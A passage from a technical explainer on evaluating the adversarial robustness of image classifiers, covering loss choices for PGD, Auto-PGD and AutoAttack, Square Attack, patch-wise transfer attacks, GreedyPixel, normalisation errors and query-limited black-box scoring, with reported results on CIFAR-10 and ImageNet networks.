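The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks it was based on, but much less well as a general rule, because PGD also needs a suitable step size and a loss whose gradient points in a useful direction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why PGD overestimates robustness.

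### Which loss to climb

Cross-entropy is the natural first choice, since training already uses it. If z_y is the logit of the correct label and pᵢ the probability of label i, its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i.

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term shrinks towards zero. In exact arithmetic, a tiny nonzero slope would still have a positive or negative sign. But a computer may round the slope to zero, which has sign 0, and then the colour value does not change.

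*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the logit gaps at which rounding erases parts of the gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual choice, a wrong label's probability becomes exactly zero once its logit is about 103 below the largest one. In 16-bit arithmetic, a gap of about 17 is enough. A gap of about 17 also causes a problem in 32-bit arithmetic, because the correct label's probability, p_y, rounds to 1 and the part of the gradient that would push the correct logit down disappears.

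A network can have gaps that large without being any harder to fool. Multiplying all its logits by 100 changes no label, but it can wipe out the gradient of the cross-entropy. Margin losses avoid this by looking at the logits directly. The version from Carlini and Wagner, usually called the CW loss, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides that margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

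DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Three logits, with the first belonging to the correct label, show how the losses respond to rescaling in 32-bit arithmetic.

| | Logits 12, 9, 4 | Logits 1200, 900, 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.049 | 0 |
| Share of the runner-up's slope in its gradient | 0.047 | 0 |
| CW loss | −3 | −300 |
| DLR loss | −0.375 | −0.375 |

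Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. With cross-entropy, even Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD only lowered accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. With a targeted DLR loss, the same method lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, which confirms that the scale of the logits caused the failure.

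Cross-entropy sometimes works better than the DLR loss. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 44.75%, compared with 46.03% for the untargeted DLR loss. It also did best on classifiers with a random component, whose label for one image can vary from run to run. A change that barely causes an error on one run may fail on the next, but cross-entropy keeps lowering confidence in the correct label after the first error.

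Yu and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss but rescaled the logits to reduce rounding error. They divided the logits by the current gap between the top two, treated as a constant, and multiplied them by a factor derived to minimise that error. On a strong CIFAR-10 network, this single attack lowered accuracy to 65.95%, compared with 65.87% for AutoAttack. On another network, trained with a method called MMA, it lowered accuracy only to 47.05%, compared with 39.76% for AutoAttack, so a varied set of attacks is still useful even with a better loss.

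### Auto-PGD

A large step explores the box quickly but cannot settle on a peak in the loss, while a small step settles on the nearest one. Croce and Hein observed that the loss soon stops rising with any fixed step size, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them only when progress stalls.

```
step = 2 * budget;  z = starting image;  best = z
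for k = 1 to 100:
    goal = clip(z + step * sign(gradient at z))
    new  = clip(z + 0.75 * (goal - z) + 0.25 * (z - previous z))
    if loss(new) > loss(best): best = new
    previous z = z;  z = new
    if k is a checkpoint and progress has stalled:
        step = step / 2
        z = best
```

The first step has no momentum term and is as long as the box is wide. With a budget of 4 levels, the step is 8 levels, so it moves every value with a non-zero slope to an edge of its range. Each later step adds three quarters of the new move to a quarter of the previous one. Suppose a value of 120 has just gone from 116 to 124 and the new slope points down. Without momentum it would go back to 116, but with momentum it moves by 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 8 = −4 levels, to 120.

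With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early phase of wide exploration is the longest. At each checkpoint, the method halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far, because short steps are most useful near a good candidate.

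With Auto-PGD, the tester chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with DLR. It did worse mostly on networks where an extreme fixed step of twice the budget worked best. On those networks the gradient gave little useful information, and PGD was in effect searching at random.

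Adapting the step size brought a modest gain on average. With cross-entropy loss, mean robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD's loss to DLR lowered it to 48.53%. For a tester with time to fix only one thing in an old PGD script, the loss is the better candidate.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks that work differently. The default settings are the same for every dataset and network:

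| Attack | What it searches for | Runs per image | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Any wrong label | 1 | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | One of the 9 likeliest wrong labels | 9 | 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | The smallest change that reaches one of those labels | 9 | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label, by random search without gradients | 1 | 5,000 queries |

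The targeted DLR loss replaces the highest wrong logit with the target label's logit and changes the divisor to the largest logit minus the average of the third and fourth largest. With the old divisor, a target in third place would give a loss of exactly −1 whatever the image, leaving no gradient to follow. The new divisor needs four logits, so a classifier with only two or three labels requires a different loss.

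FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that works rather than starting from a budget. It treats the boundary between the correct label and the target as locally flat, steps towards it, and tries to end up just across it. The attack succeeds if the resulting change fits within the budget.

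Croce and colleagues run the four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones, so weak networks are quick to test. An image that survives all four has been through 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 further queries. The set has not changed since 2020, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four.

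Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough. The first network comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the other four come from 2019 and 2020 papers. The figures are robust accuracy in %, measured at 8/255 for the first four networks and at 0.031 (about 7.9/255) for the last.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
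|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first two networks, the attacks that use gradients give nearly the same result, and combining them changes little. On Wang and Zhang's network, the combined figure is almost two points below that of the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. Xiao and colleagues' network makes gradients unreliable, and the attack that doesn't use them does best. If a tester can run only one attack, the targeted Auto-PGD is the safest choice. It was always within 12 points of the best single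 attack across the networks in the study, whereas Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

### Why fixed settings mattered

Before 2020, the people who proposed a defence usually chose the step size, number of steps and loss used to test it. A bad choice made their defence look better, and readers couldn't detect the mistake from the resulting score. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, without adjusting it, on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

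Tuning doesn't account for all of those drops. AutoAttack also added a new loss, target classes and two other types of attack, and many of the original papers had used only PGD or FGSM. But a fixed procedure leaves researchers no settings to get wrong when they test a defence, and two laboratories that run it on the same network should get nearly the same result.

Scionis and colleagues point out that testers cannot adjust AutoAttack to use less computation or to attack more strongly, and cannot tell how far its result is from the worst case. Their replacement draws on a pool of attacks and adds queries (forward or backward passes through the network) where they most improve the result on 17 training models. With 12,000 queries per image, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 other models when they compared whole L-infinity robustness curves. A modified Auto-PGD received 7,500 of those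 queries, so the replacement partly rearranges what AutoAttack already contains.

### Steps, restarts and targets

A tester who runs PGD by hand still has to make these choices, and they can move the score by several points. Mądry and colleagues give the accuracy of their MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 for different lengths and numbers of runs (robust accuracy in %, 2017):

| | 1 random start | 20 random starts |
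|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 steps | 91.8 | 89.3 |

With a step size of 0.01, 40 steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, but the box is 0.6 wide. Using 100 steps may help partly because every value can then reach either edge. At a minimum, the number of steps times the step size should exceed twice the budget. Twenty short runs found more errors than one long run but took eight times as much computation. With restarts, an image counts as robust only if no run finds an error. Averaging the accuracy over the runs would instead estimate accuracy against a single run.

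Targets help for a similar reason, since each one sends the search in a different direction. Carlini and Wagner regarded an untargeted attack as a substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the best result. The substitute takes less computation but is often less accurate. Croce and Hein's results mostly support this view. They compared Auto-PGD with nine targets to the untargeted version with five restarts on 36 networks, mostly for CIFAR-10 with a few for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version gave the lower accuracy on 35 of them. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one. The comparison slightly favors the targeted version, because nine runs take more computation than five. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually gave the lower accuracy.

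By contrast, the procedure of Scionis and colleagues allocated 8,700 of its 12,000 queries for L-infinity budgets to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. Its attacks search for the smallest change rather than the highest loss, which may be why targeted runs added so little. A tester with a plain PGD script still has good reason to try both random restarts and targeted runs.

In all these tests, a targeted run counts as a success if it produces any wrong label, even one other than its target. Some papers count only the target label as a success, which gives a lower attack success rate and makes the same network look more robust.

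### Normalisation belongs inside the model

The last choice, how to scale the pixels, is easy to overlook because it is made before the attack begins. Software for ImageNet networks usually rescales pixels to between 0 and 1, subtracts each colour channel's average and divides by its standard deviation. The usual standard deviation for red is 0.229, so a budget of 4/255, or 0.0157, becomes 0.0157 / 0.229 = 0.0685 in the units that the network receives. Green and blue have standard deviations of 0.224 and 0.225, so their budgets are slightly larger.

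If a tester attacks the normalised values with a budget of 0.0157, the red values move by at most 0.0157 × 0.229 = 0.0036 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 0.9 of an intensity level. The tester would then report robust accuracy at 4 levels after testing changes of less than 1. The opposite mistake, using a budget of 0.0685 on images scaled from 0 to 1, allows changes of 17 levels and makes the network look far worse than it is.

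Normalisation can also cause clipping errors. With the usual red average of 0.485, black becomes −2.12 and full red becomes 2.25. An attack that clips normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 forces every red value into levels 124 to 182, which breaks the budget for any pixel well outside that range. Normalisation can also make older papers hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an 87.15% error rate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, but they applied that budget to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be converted to levels without their preprocessing code.

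The remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model and give the attack ordinary pixel values.

```
def model(image):                      # image runs from 0 to 1
    return network((image - mean) / deviation)
```

Backpropagation carries the slopes through the subtraction and division, and because the standard deviations are positive, no slope changes sign. One budget then applies to all three channels, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 is correct. To check the set-up, the tester can subtract the original image from the attacked one, multiply by 255 and look at the largest entry. With a budget of 4/255, it should be 4 or very slightly less. A result of 0.9 or 17 means the budget is in the wrong units.

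## Building the change from squares, blocks and single pixels

Gradient attacks use the gradient of the loss to decide whether to raise or lower each colour value. If every value moves by the full budget, only the signs of the changes are left to choose. A tester can search over these signs directly by flipping some, querying the model, and keeping the flips if the loss rises. This search needs only the model's output scores, so it suits a black-box test. It also works on networks whose gradients are misleading.

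### Why the two extremes are usually enough

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, justify the restriction with the same straight-line estimate of the loss that FGSM uses. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) writes out the resulting problem, with g for the gradient at the original image x:

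maximise x_adv · g, subject to −ε ≤ x_adv − x ≤ ε for every colour value.

Each colour value adds its own term to the sum, and a term that rises steadily in one direction is largest at the end of the range. At least one best solution therefore lies at a corner of the box, where every value has moved by the full budget. FGSM solves this problem once, and PGD solves it at each step.

This also holds for a nonlinear loss if the loss is convex in each colour value separately, because a convex curve is highest at one of its ends. But if raising a value by 2 levels increases the loss and raising it by 4 brings it back down, the loss may be highest somewhere between the extremes. A search over signs can then miss an error, so its result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a looser one.

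With a budget of 4 levels, requiring every color value to change by exactly +4 or -4 cuts the number of candidates for a 224 by 224 image from 9^150,528 to 2^150,528, which still has more than 45,000 digits. Moon and colleagues call the exact problem NP-hard because trying every combination takes exponentially many queries, but that reason rules out only brute force.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, checked how often a real attack ends at the extremes. They took 1,000 successful AutoAttack examples at 4/255 and counted how far the colour values had moved (share of values in %):

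| Size of change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 70.43 | 42.23 |
| 3 levels | 8.40 | 18.47 |
| 2 levels | 6.46 | 13.59 |
| 1 level | 6.14 | 12.51 |
| 0 | 8.57 | 13.2 |

The first version of the paper describes the extremes as overwhelmingly common. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet more than half of the values were not at the extremes. A later version repeats the 70.43% figure without naming the dataset.

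The other 30% does not show that intermediate values are needed. A colour value of 253 can rise by only 2 levels before it reaches 255, so a change of 2 counts as intermediate even though it is the largest increase possible. AutoAttack also stops working on an image once it finds an error, and Auto-PGD's momentum can leave values partway across their allowed range at that point. Moon and colleagues instead ran PGD until it converged, with a budget of 8 levels on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and found most values at the extremes. They report a similar pattern on ImageNet, which suggests that early stopping explains much of the 58% there. Some values may still do more damage in the middle of their range. A tester can check this with one extra query per successful example, after pushing every changed value to the extreme in the direction it was changed.

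### Coarse blocks first, then finer ones

Moon and colleagues describe a change by the set of positions that increase by the full budget, while all other positions decrease by the same amount. Adding a position to the set or removing one flips the sign of the change at that position.

For example, the four-pixel classifier from the first section has weights of +0.05, −0.03, +0.02 and −0.04 per level and a clean score of +0.30. With the set empty, all four pixels go down by 4 levels, and the score stays at +0.30 because the weights add up to zero. Adding pixel 4 moves it from −4 to +4, a rise of 8 levels, which lowers the score by 0.32 to −0.02, so the classifier gets the image wrong. Adding pixel 2 lowers the score to −0.26, and no further flip lowers it. The search used only the scores to find the same change that the gradient's sign gave.

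Now suppose that pixels 1 and 2 must move together, and pixels 3 and 4 as well. Raising the second pair lowers the score by 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, and raising the first pair would undo that gain. The lowest score the tester can reach is therefore 0.14, and a tester who stopped here would wrongly count the image as robust. Once the pairs are split, pixel 2 can go up on its own, which lowers the score to −0.10, and moving pixel 3 down lowers it to −0.26.

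Moon and colleagues start with square blocks 32 pixels wide for ImageNet and 4 pixels wide for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they build the change at 256 by 256 and stretch it to the network's 299 by 299. Each colour channel has its own blocks, so both settings start with 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. The search adds blocks to the set as long as this raises the loss, then removes blocks under the same condition. It then cuts each block into four and carries the signs over to the finer grid.

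To save queries, the search keeps a list of blocks ranked by their last known gain and rechecks only the top one. If that block still beats the next, the search accepts it without testing the rest. This shortcut is strictly correct only if a flip never becomes more useful after other flips, a property called submodularity. If the property held, the better of the final set and its complement would reach at least a third of the best possible value. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel example in which it fails, where a flip raises the loss by 0.57 on its own but by 1.43 after the other pixel has flipped. They prove a weaker bound that depends on how badly the property fails. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the basic search, without blocks or the shortcut, ended with slightly higher losses than PGD.

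Their main CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 correctly labelled images, a budget of 8 levels and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Using only the network's outputs and at most 20,000 queries per image, the search caused errors on 48.0% of the images. PGD, which has full access to the network, caused errors on 47.2% in 20 steps, a difference of 8 images. AutoAttack, which also uses full access, does slightly better than both on this network, at about 50%.

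On ImageNet, they attacked a standardly trained Inception v3 with at most 10,000 queries per image (success rate in %, 2019):

| Budget | In levels | Block search | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 81.3 | 99.5 |
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 95.9 | 99.9 |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 98.5 | 99.9 |

The gap between the two methods grows from 1.4 points to 18.2 as the budget shrinks. PGD finds an error within 2.55 levels for almost every image, so the block search ran out of queries on many of them. It never reached single pixels, because the first three grids have 192, 768 and 3,072 blocks and the next has 12,288, more than the query limit even at one query per block.

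### Random squares that shrink

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) dropped the fixed grid. Its search starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, the red, green and blue values each move up or down at random by the full budget. The search then repeats the following steps.

1. Choose a random position for a square of the current size.
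2. For each colour channel, choose plus or minus the budget at random and apply it to the whole square.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it raises the CW loss, and otherwise restore the old values.
4. Stop if the label is wrong or the queries have run out.

In the code, step 2 adds or subtracts twice the budget and clips the result. With a budget of 4 levels, adding 8 moves a value from −4 to +4, while a value already at +4 goes to +12 and is clipped back to +4. Every value therefore stays at plus or minus the budget, unless that would take the pixel outside the 0 to 255 scale.

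The tester sets only one number, the share p of pixels that a square covers at the start. With a limit of 10,000 iterations, the search halves p after iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For other limits, the schedule scales in proportion. The square's side length is √p times the image width, rounded to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of 1. The ImageNet tests start with p = 0.05, which gives the following values.

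| From iteration | Side at 224 × 224 | Side at 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 10 | 35 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 4 |
| 200 | 18 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 6 | 1 |
| 6,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 8,000 | 3 | 1 |

On a picture the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the search therefore changes single pixels for the last 8,000 of its 10,000 iterations.

Andriushchenko and colleagues base their argument for squares on the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. A filter's output can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights that lie over altered pixels. This limit is largest when the filter's whole window falls inside the altered area. They prove that, for a given number of altered pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most such windows. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 windows,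 a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 by 12 rectangle contains 10, while scattered pixels may contain none.

The proof shows only how many filters could change by the maximum amount. A filter reaches that maximum when the signs of the change match the signs of its weights. A square with one sign per channel can match them only if the filter's weights within each channel all share a sign. The experiments are better evidence. They compared variants of the search on a standardly trained ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 0.05, or 12.75 levels. Every variant fooled the network on every image, so the table compares only speed.

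| Pixels changed per update | Signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

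Most of the gain comes from grouping the pixels into squares, which cuts the mean number of queries from 401 to 153. Giving each square one sign per channel then roughly halves the mean, to 73. Using squares instead of rectangles helps less. The stripes help mainly on easy images, where they more than halve the median.

At the same budget, with at most 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. On Inception v3, Moon and colleagues' search failed on 1.5% of images and needed 722 queries on average, compared with 197 for Square Attack. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone changed the classification for at least half of the images it fooled.

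Square Attack can also rival gradient attacks on robust networks if it has enough queries. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, 50 runs of 20,000 queries reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.25%, while the best white-box result at the time was 88.13%. On a network trained with TRADES, it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, while the previous best attack had left it at 93.33%. Its advantage is larger where gradients are misleading. On an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a single run of Square Attack lowered accuracy to 2.6%, while PGD left it at 70.6% after one run and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts.

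### Passing clipped noise to neighbouring pixels

Testers who can't query the model while they build the change have to build it on a surrogate and hope that it also works on the target. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed a gradient attack for this case in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*. They observed that different networks rely on different parts of a picture, but that each network's important pixels form clusters. A change whose pixels also move in clusters should therefore be more likely to affect a network that the tester has never seen. The change covers the whole image, despite the word "patch", and stays within the usual limit for every colour value.

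The method modifies the iterative sign attack of Kurakin and colleagues in two ways. First, it multiplies the step size, which is normally the budget divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 16 levels and 10 steps, the normal step is 1.6 levels. In most of their single-surrogate tests, Gao and colleagues multiply it by 10, so that one step covers the whole budget. Steps this large would soon exceed the budget, and ordinary clipping would discard the excess. The second change is to keep a running total of the steps at each position and pass any amount over the budget on to neighbouring pixels.

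The method averages the excess of the pixels surrounding the centre pixel in a small window. It multiplies the sign of that average by a fixed amount (16 levels in these tests) and adds the result to the centre pixel. It then clips the image to the budget as usual.

Suppose a value rises by 16 levels in the first step, and its slope then turns negative. An ordinary step of 16 would return it to its original value. Suppose also that five of its eight neighbours have a running total of +32, one has −32 and two are at 0. Their excesses are +16, −16 and 0 respectively, which average +8 across the eight neighbours. The centre value therefore receives another +16, which cancels its own step, so it stays at the top of its range along with most of its neighbours.

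Gao and colleagues built changes of up to 16 levels on Inception v3 and tried them on four other standardly trained networks (success rate in %, 2020):

| Attack on the surrogate | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 38.0 | 33.1 | 33.9 | 41.4 |
| Ten small steps | 29.6 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 54.1 | 43.5 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
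| Patch-wise method | 58.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 61.7 |

Small pixel-by-pixel steps fooled the surrogate on every image but transferred worst. The patch-wise method roughly doubled or tripled their success rate on other networks. Momentum, which averages the gradient over steps, gave much of the same gain, except on DenseNet-161. That network takes smaller images, so the testers had to shrink the altered images first. Gao and colleagues suggest that clustered changes survive shrinking better, which makes sense because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels.

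The best window size depended on how the network under test was trained. It was 3 by 3 for networks with standard training and 7 by 7 for networks trained partly on adversarial examples from other models. For networks with stronger adversarial training, it was 21 by 21 when the surrogate had standard training.

Transfer to that third group was poor. Patch-wise changes built on four standard networks at once fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on only 8.5% of images, compared with 0.8% for changes built in ten small steps. The patch-wise method fooled the same ResNet-152 on 62.0% of images when the surrogate was another adversarially trained network, and on 88.1% when it used the ResNet-152's own gradients. A tester who tried only standard surrogates would have badly overestimated the ResNet-152's robustness, even at 16 levels.

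### All eight sign patterns of one pixel

GreedyPixel changes one pixel at a time rather than a large block. A pixel has three colour values, and if each can only go up or down by the full budget, there are 2³ = 8 possible changes. The method tries all eight, keeps the best, and moves on to the next pixel.

```
rank the pixels by the size of their slopes on a surrogate model
repeat, starting with the highest-ranked pixel:
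    try all 8 patterns of +budget and -budget on this pixel
    if the best one raises the CW loss, keep it
    otherwise leave the pixel as it was
    stop if the label is wrong or the queries have run out
```

The surrogate only sets the order in which the search visits the pixels. The search accepts or rejects each change using the scores of the model under test, so a poor surrogate wastes queries but can't make the search accept a harmful change.

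A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so one pass over all of them takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 queries. Wang and colleagues tested a standardly trained WideResNet-28-10 at 4/255 and caused an error on all 1,000 images. They used 1,997 queries on average, enough to visit about 250 pixels, or a quarter of the image.

Adversarially trained networks are a harder test, and here they also show how much the restriction to extremes costs. Wang and colleagues ran GreedyPixel on three of them, again on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 (success rate in %):

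| Network | GreedyPixel, 20,000 queries | GreedyPixel, gradient order | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| XCiT-S12 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 21.8 |

A search that tries only extreme values and uses only the model's outputs came within half a point of AutoAttack each time, so these restrictions make the attack only slightly less effective on these networks. The results also weaken one of the paper's arguments for GreedyPixel, that it avoids the poor local solutions in which gradient attacks get stuck. In one of the paper's plots, GreedyPixel reaches a lower loss than PGD, but AutoAttack, which relies mostly on gradients, found slightly more errors on all three networks.

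Because GreedyPixel stops at the first error, it usually leaves most of the picture untouched. Thirty people judged the changes invisible in 49 of 50 ImageNet pictures from the version with gradient ordering, compared with 38 of 50 from AutoAttack. GreedyPixel's pictures therefore better illustrate how little change can cause an error, but this doesn't affect an L-infinity score, because both kinds of change are equally large by that measure.

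### When the query limit sets the score

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues attacked three standardly trained networks at 4/255, using 1,000 images at 224 by 224 pixels. They ran GreedyPixel once with the network's own gradients to order the pixels and no query limit, and once with a surrogate's ordering and at most 20,000 queries (success rate in %):

| Network | Own gradients, no limit | Surrogate ordering, 20,000 queries |
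|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 100.0 | 37.8 |

Robust accuracy on these images is zero for all three networks. The left-hand column shows that a change of at most 4 levels can cause an error on every image for each network, and AutoAttack also found such a change for every image. The right-hand column might suggest that ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is far more robust than VGG19, but a tester would be wrong to report the 62.2% of images that survived on ViT-B/16 as its robust accuracy.

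At this image size, 20,000 queries cover only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, or 5%. An image that kept its label had survived changes to at most that 5%, with the pixels chosen by a different network. Raising the limit for ResNet-50 shows what happens when the search can reach more of the image:

| Query limit | Pixels within reach | Share of the image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,500 | 5% | 60.0% |
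| 50,000 | 6,250 | 12% | 89.2% |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 25% | 98.1% |
| 200,000 | 25,000 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 400,000 | 50,000 | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

A full pass would take 401,408 queries, slightly more than even the last row allows. Every row uses the same network and budget, and only the query limit changes.

The order of the pixels also matters. With the limit fixed at 20,000, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 54.9% of images using a random order, 60.0% using the surrogate's order, and 86.1% using the order from ResNet-50's own gradients. The better order therefore accounts for 26 points of the rise from 60.0% to 100% in the comparison above, and removing the limit accounts for the other 14.

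### Can a coarse search find the best change?

Wang and colleagues argue that a search over blocks can't guarantee the best possible change even with unlimited queries, because blocks can make only some of the patterns that single pixels can. This is true of a search that never refines its blocks, such as the paired-pixel search that stopped at a score of 0.14. The argument doesn't apply to Moon and colleagues' search, which can continue down to single pixels, or to Square Attack at 32 by 32 with the schedule above.

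On 224 by 224 images, Square Attack cannot produce some patterns. Its smallest squares are 3 pixels wide, so the last one it accepts leaves a 3 by 3 pixel area in which each channel has one sign. This rules out a perfect checkerboard, for example. But squares may overlap, and drawing one partly over another can leave a strip one pixel wide, so the attack can produce much finer patterns than a fixed 3-pixel grid would allow.

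GreedyPixel also isn't guaranteed to find the best change. At most, it guarantees that no change to a single pixel would help, but changing several pixels at once still might. Suppose two neighbouring pixels affect the margin (the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, so negative means an error) as follows:

| | Pixel 2 down | Pixel 2 up |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 down | 1 | 2 |
| Pixel 1 up | 2 | −1 |

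If both pixels are down, changing either one alone raises the margin, so a single-pixel search stays at 1. A coarser search that moves both together finds the error in one query.

Even the guarantee that no change to a single pixel can lower the loss further holds only once a full pass has changed nothing. The paper claims that one full pass is enough, but the best pattern for the first pixel may change after the search has altered the other 1,023. Moon and colleagues prove a very similar result for their own search, that no single addition or removal helps once it has converged, though in practice they run only one round on each grid to save queries. For Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues prove convergence only for a variant with independent signs, a smooth loss and no budget, and only to a point where the slope is zero.

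The paper also says that repeated passes often come close to the best possible change. The best change for a real image is unknown, so the evidence is indirect. The strongest evidence is the close match with AutoAttack on the three robust CIFAR-10 networks.

### Choosing between blocks and single pixels

Blocks are the better choice for large images when queries are limited. Moon and colleagues' search fooled Inception v3 on 81.3% of images within 10,000 queries, changing each pixel by at most 2.55 levels. GreedyPixel fooled ResNet-50 on 60.0% of images with a limit of 4 levels and 20,000 queries. This comparison is rough because the networks and images differ, but it agrees with the controlled test on ResNet-50, in which squares needed far fewer queries than scattered pixels. Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel "the strongest black-box adversarial attack to date", but they did not compare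 its success rates with those of Square Attack or Moon and colleagues' search.

Single pixels make more sense for small images, where a full pass takes few enough queries to be practical. At 32 by 32, 20,000 queries are enough for more than two passes. Single pixels are also better for finding how few pixels it takes to cause an error at a given budget. For the largest search possible using only the model's outputs, starting with blocks and finishing with single pixels is sensible, since blocks make quick progress early and single pixels can then correct any wrong signs.

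Neither kind of search should replace gradient-based attacks when the tester has the model's gradients, but Square Attack is still worth running as a second check. Both kinds also work when only one part of the image may change, if the tester picks squares or pixels only from that part.

Testers should report any score from a query-based search with the query limit and the share of the image that the search could reach. If possible, they should also give the success rate at several limits. For ResNet-50, success rose by 29 points between 20,000 and 50,000 queries but by only 0.3 points between 200,000 and 400,000, so a tester who stopped at 20,000 would have greatly underestimated the success rate.

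## Confining a bounded change to one region

Papers use the word "patch" for three kinds of change. In the patch-wise attack of Gao and colleagues, as in Square Attack, neighbouring pixels change together, but the change covers the whole image. A region-confined perturbation changes pixels in one area, within a budget such as 8/255, and leaves the rest unchanged. The best-known kind, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a sticker with no limit on its colours. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker can print such a sticker and put it on a real object such as a stop sign, so the pattern has to work on many pictures, angles and positions.

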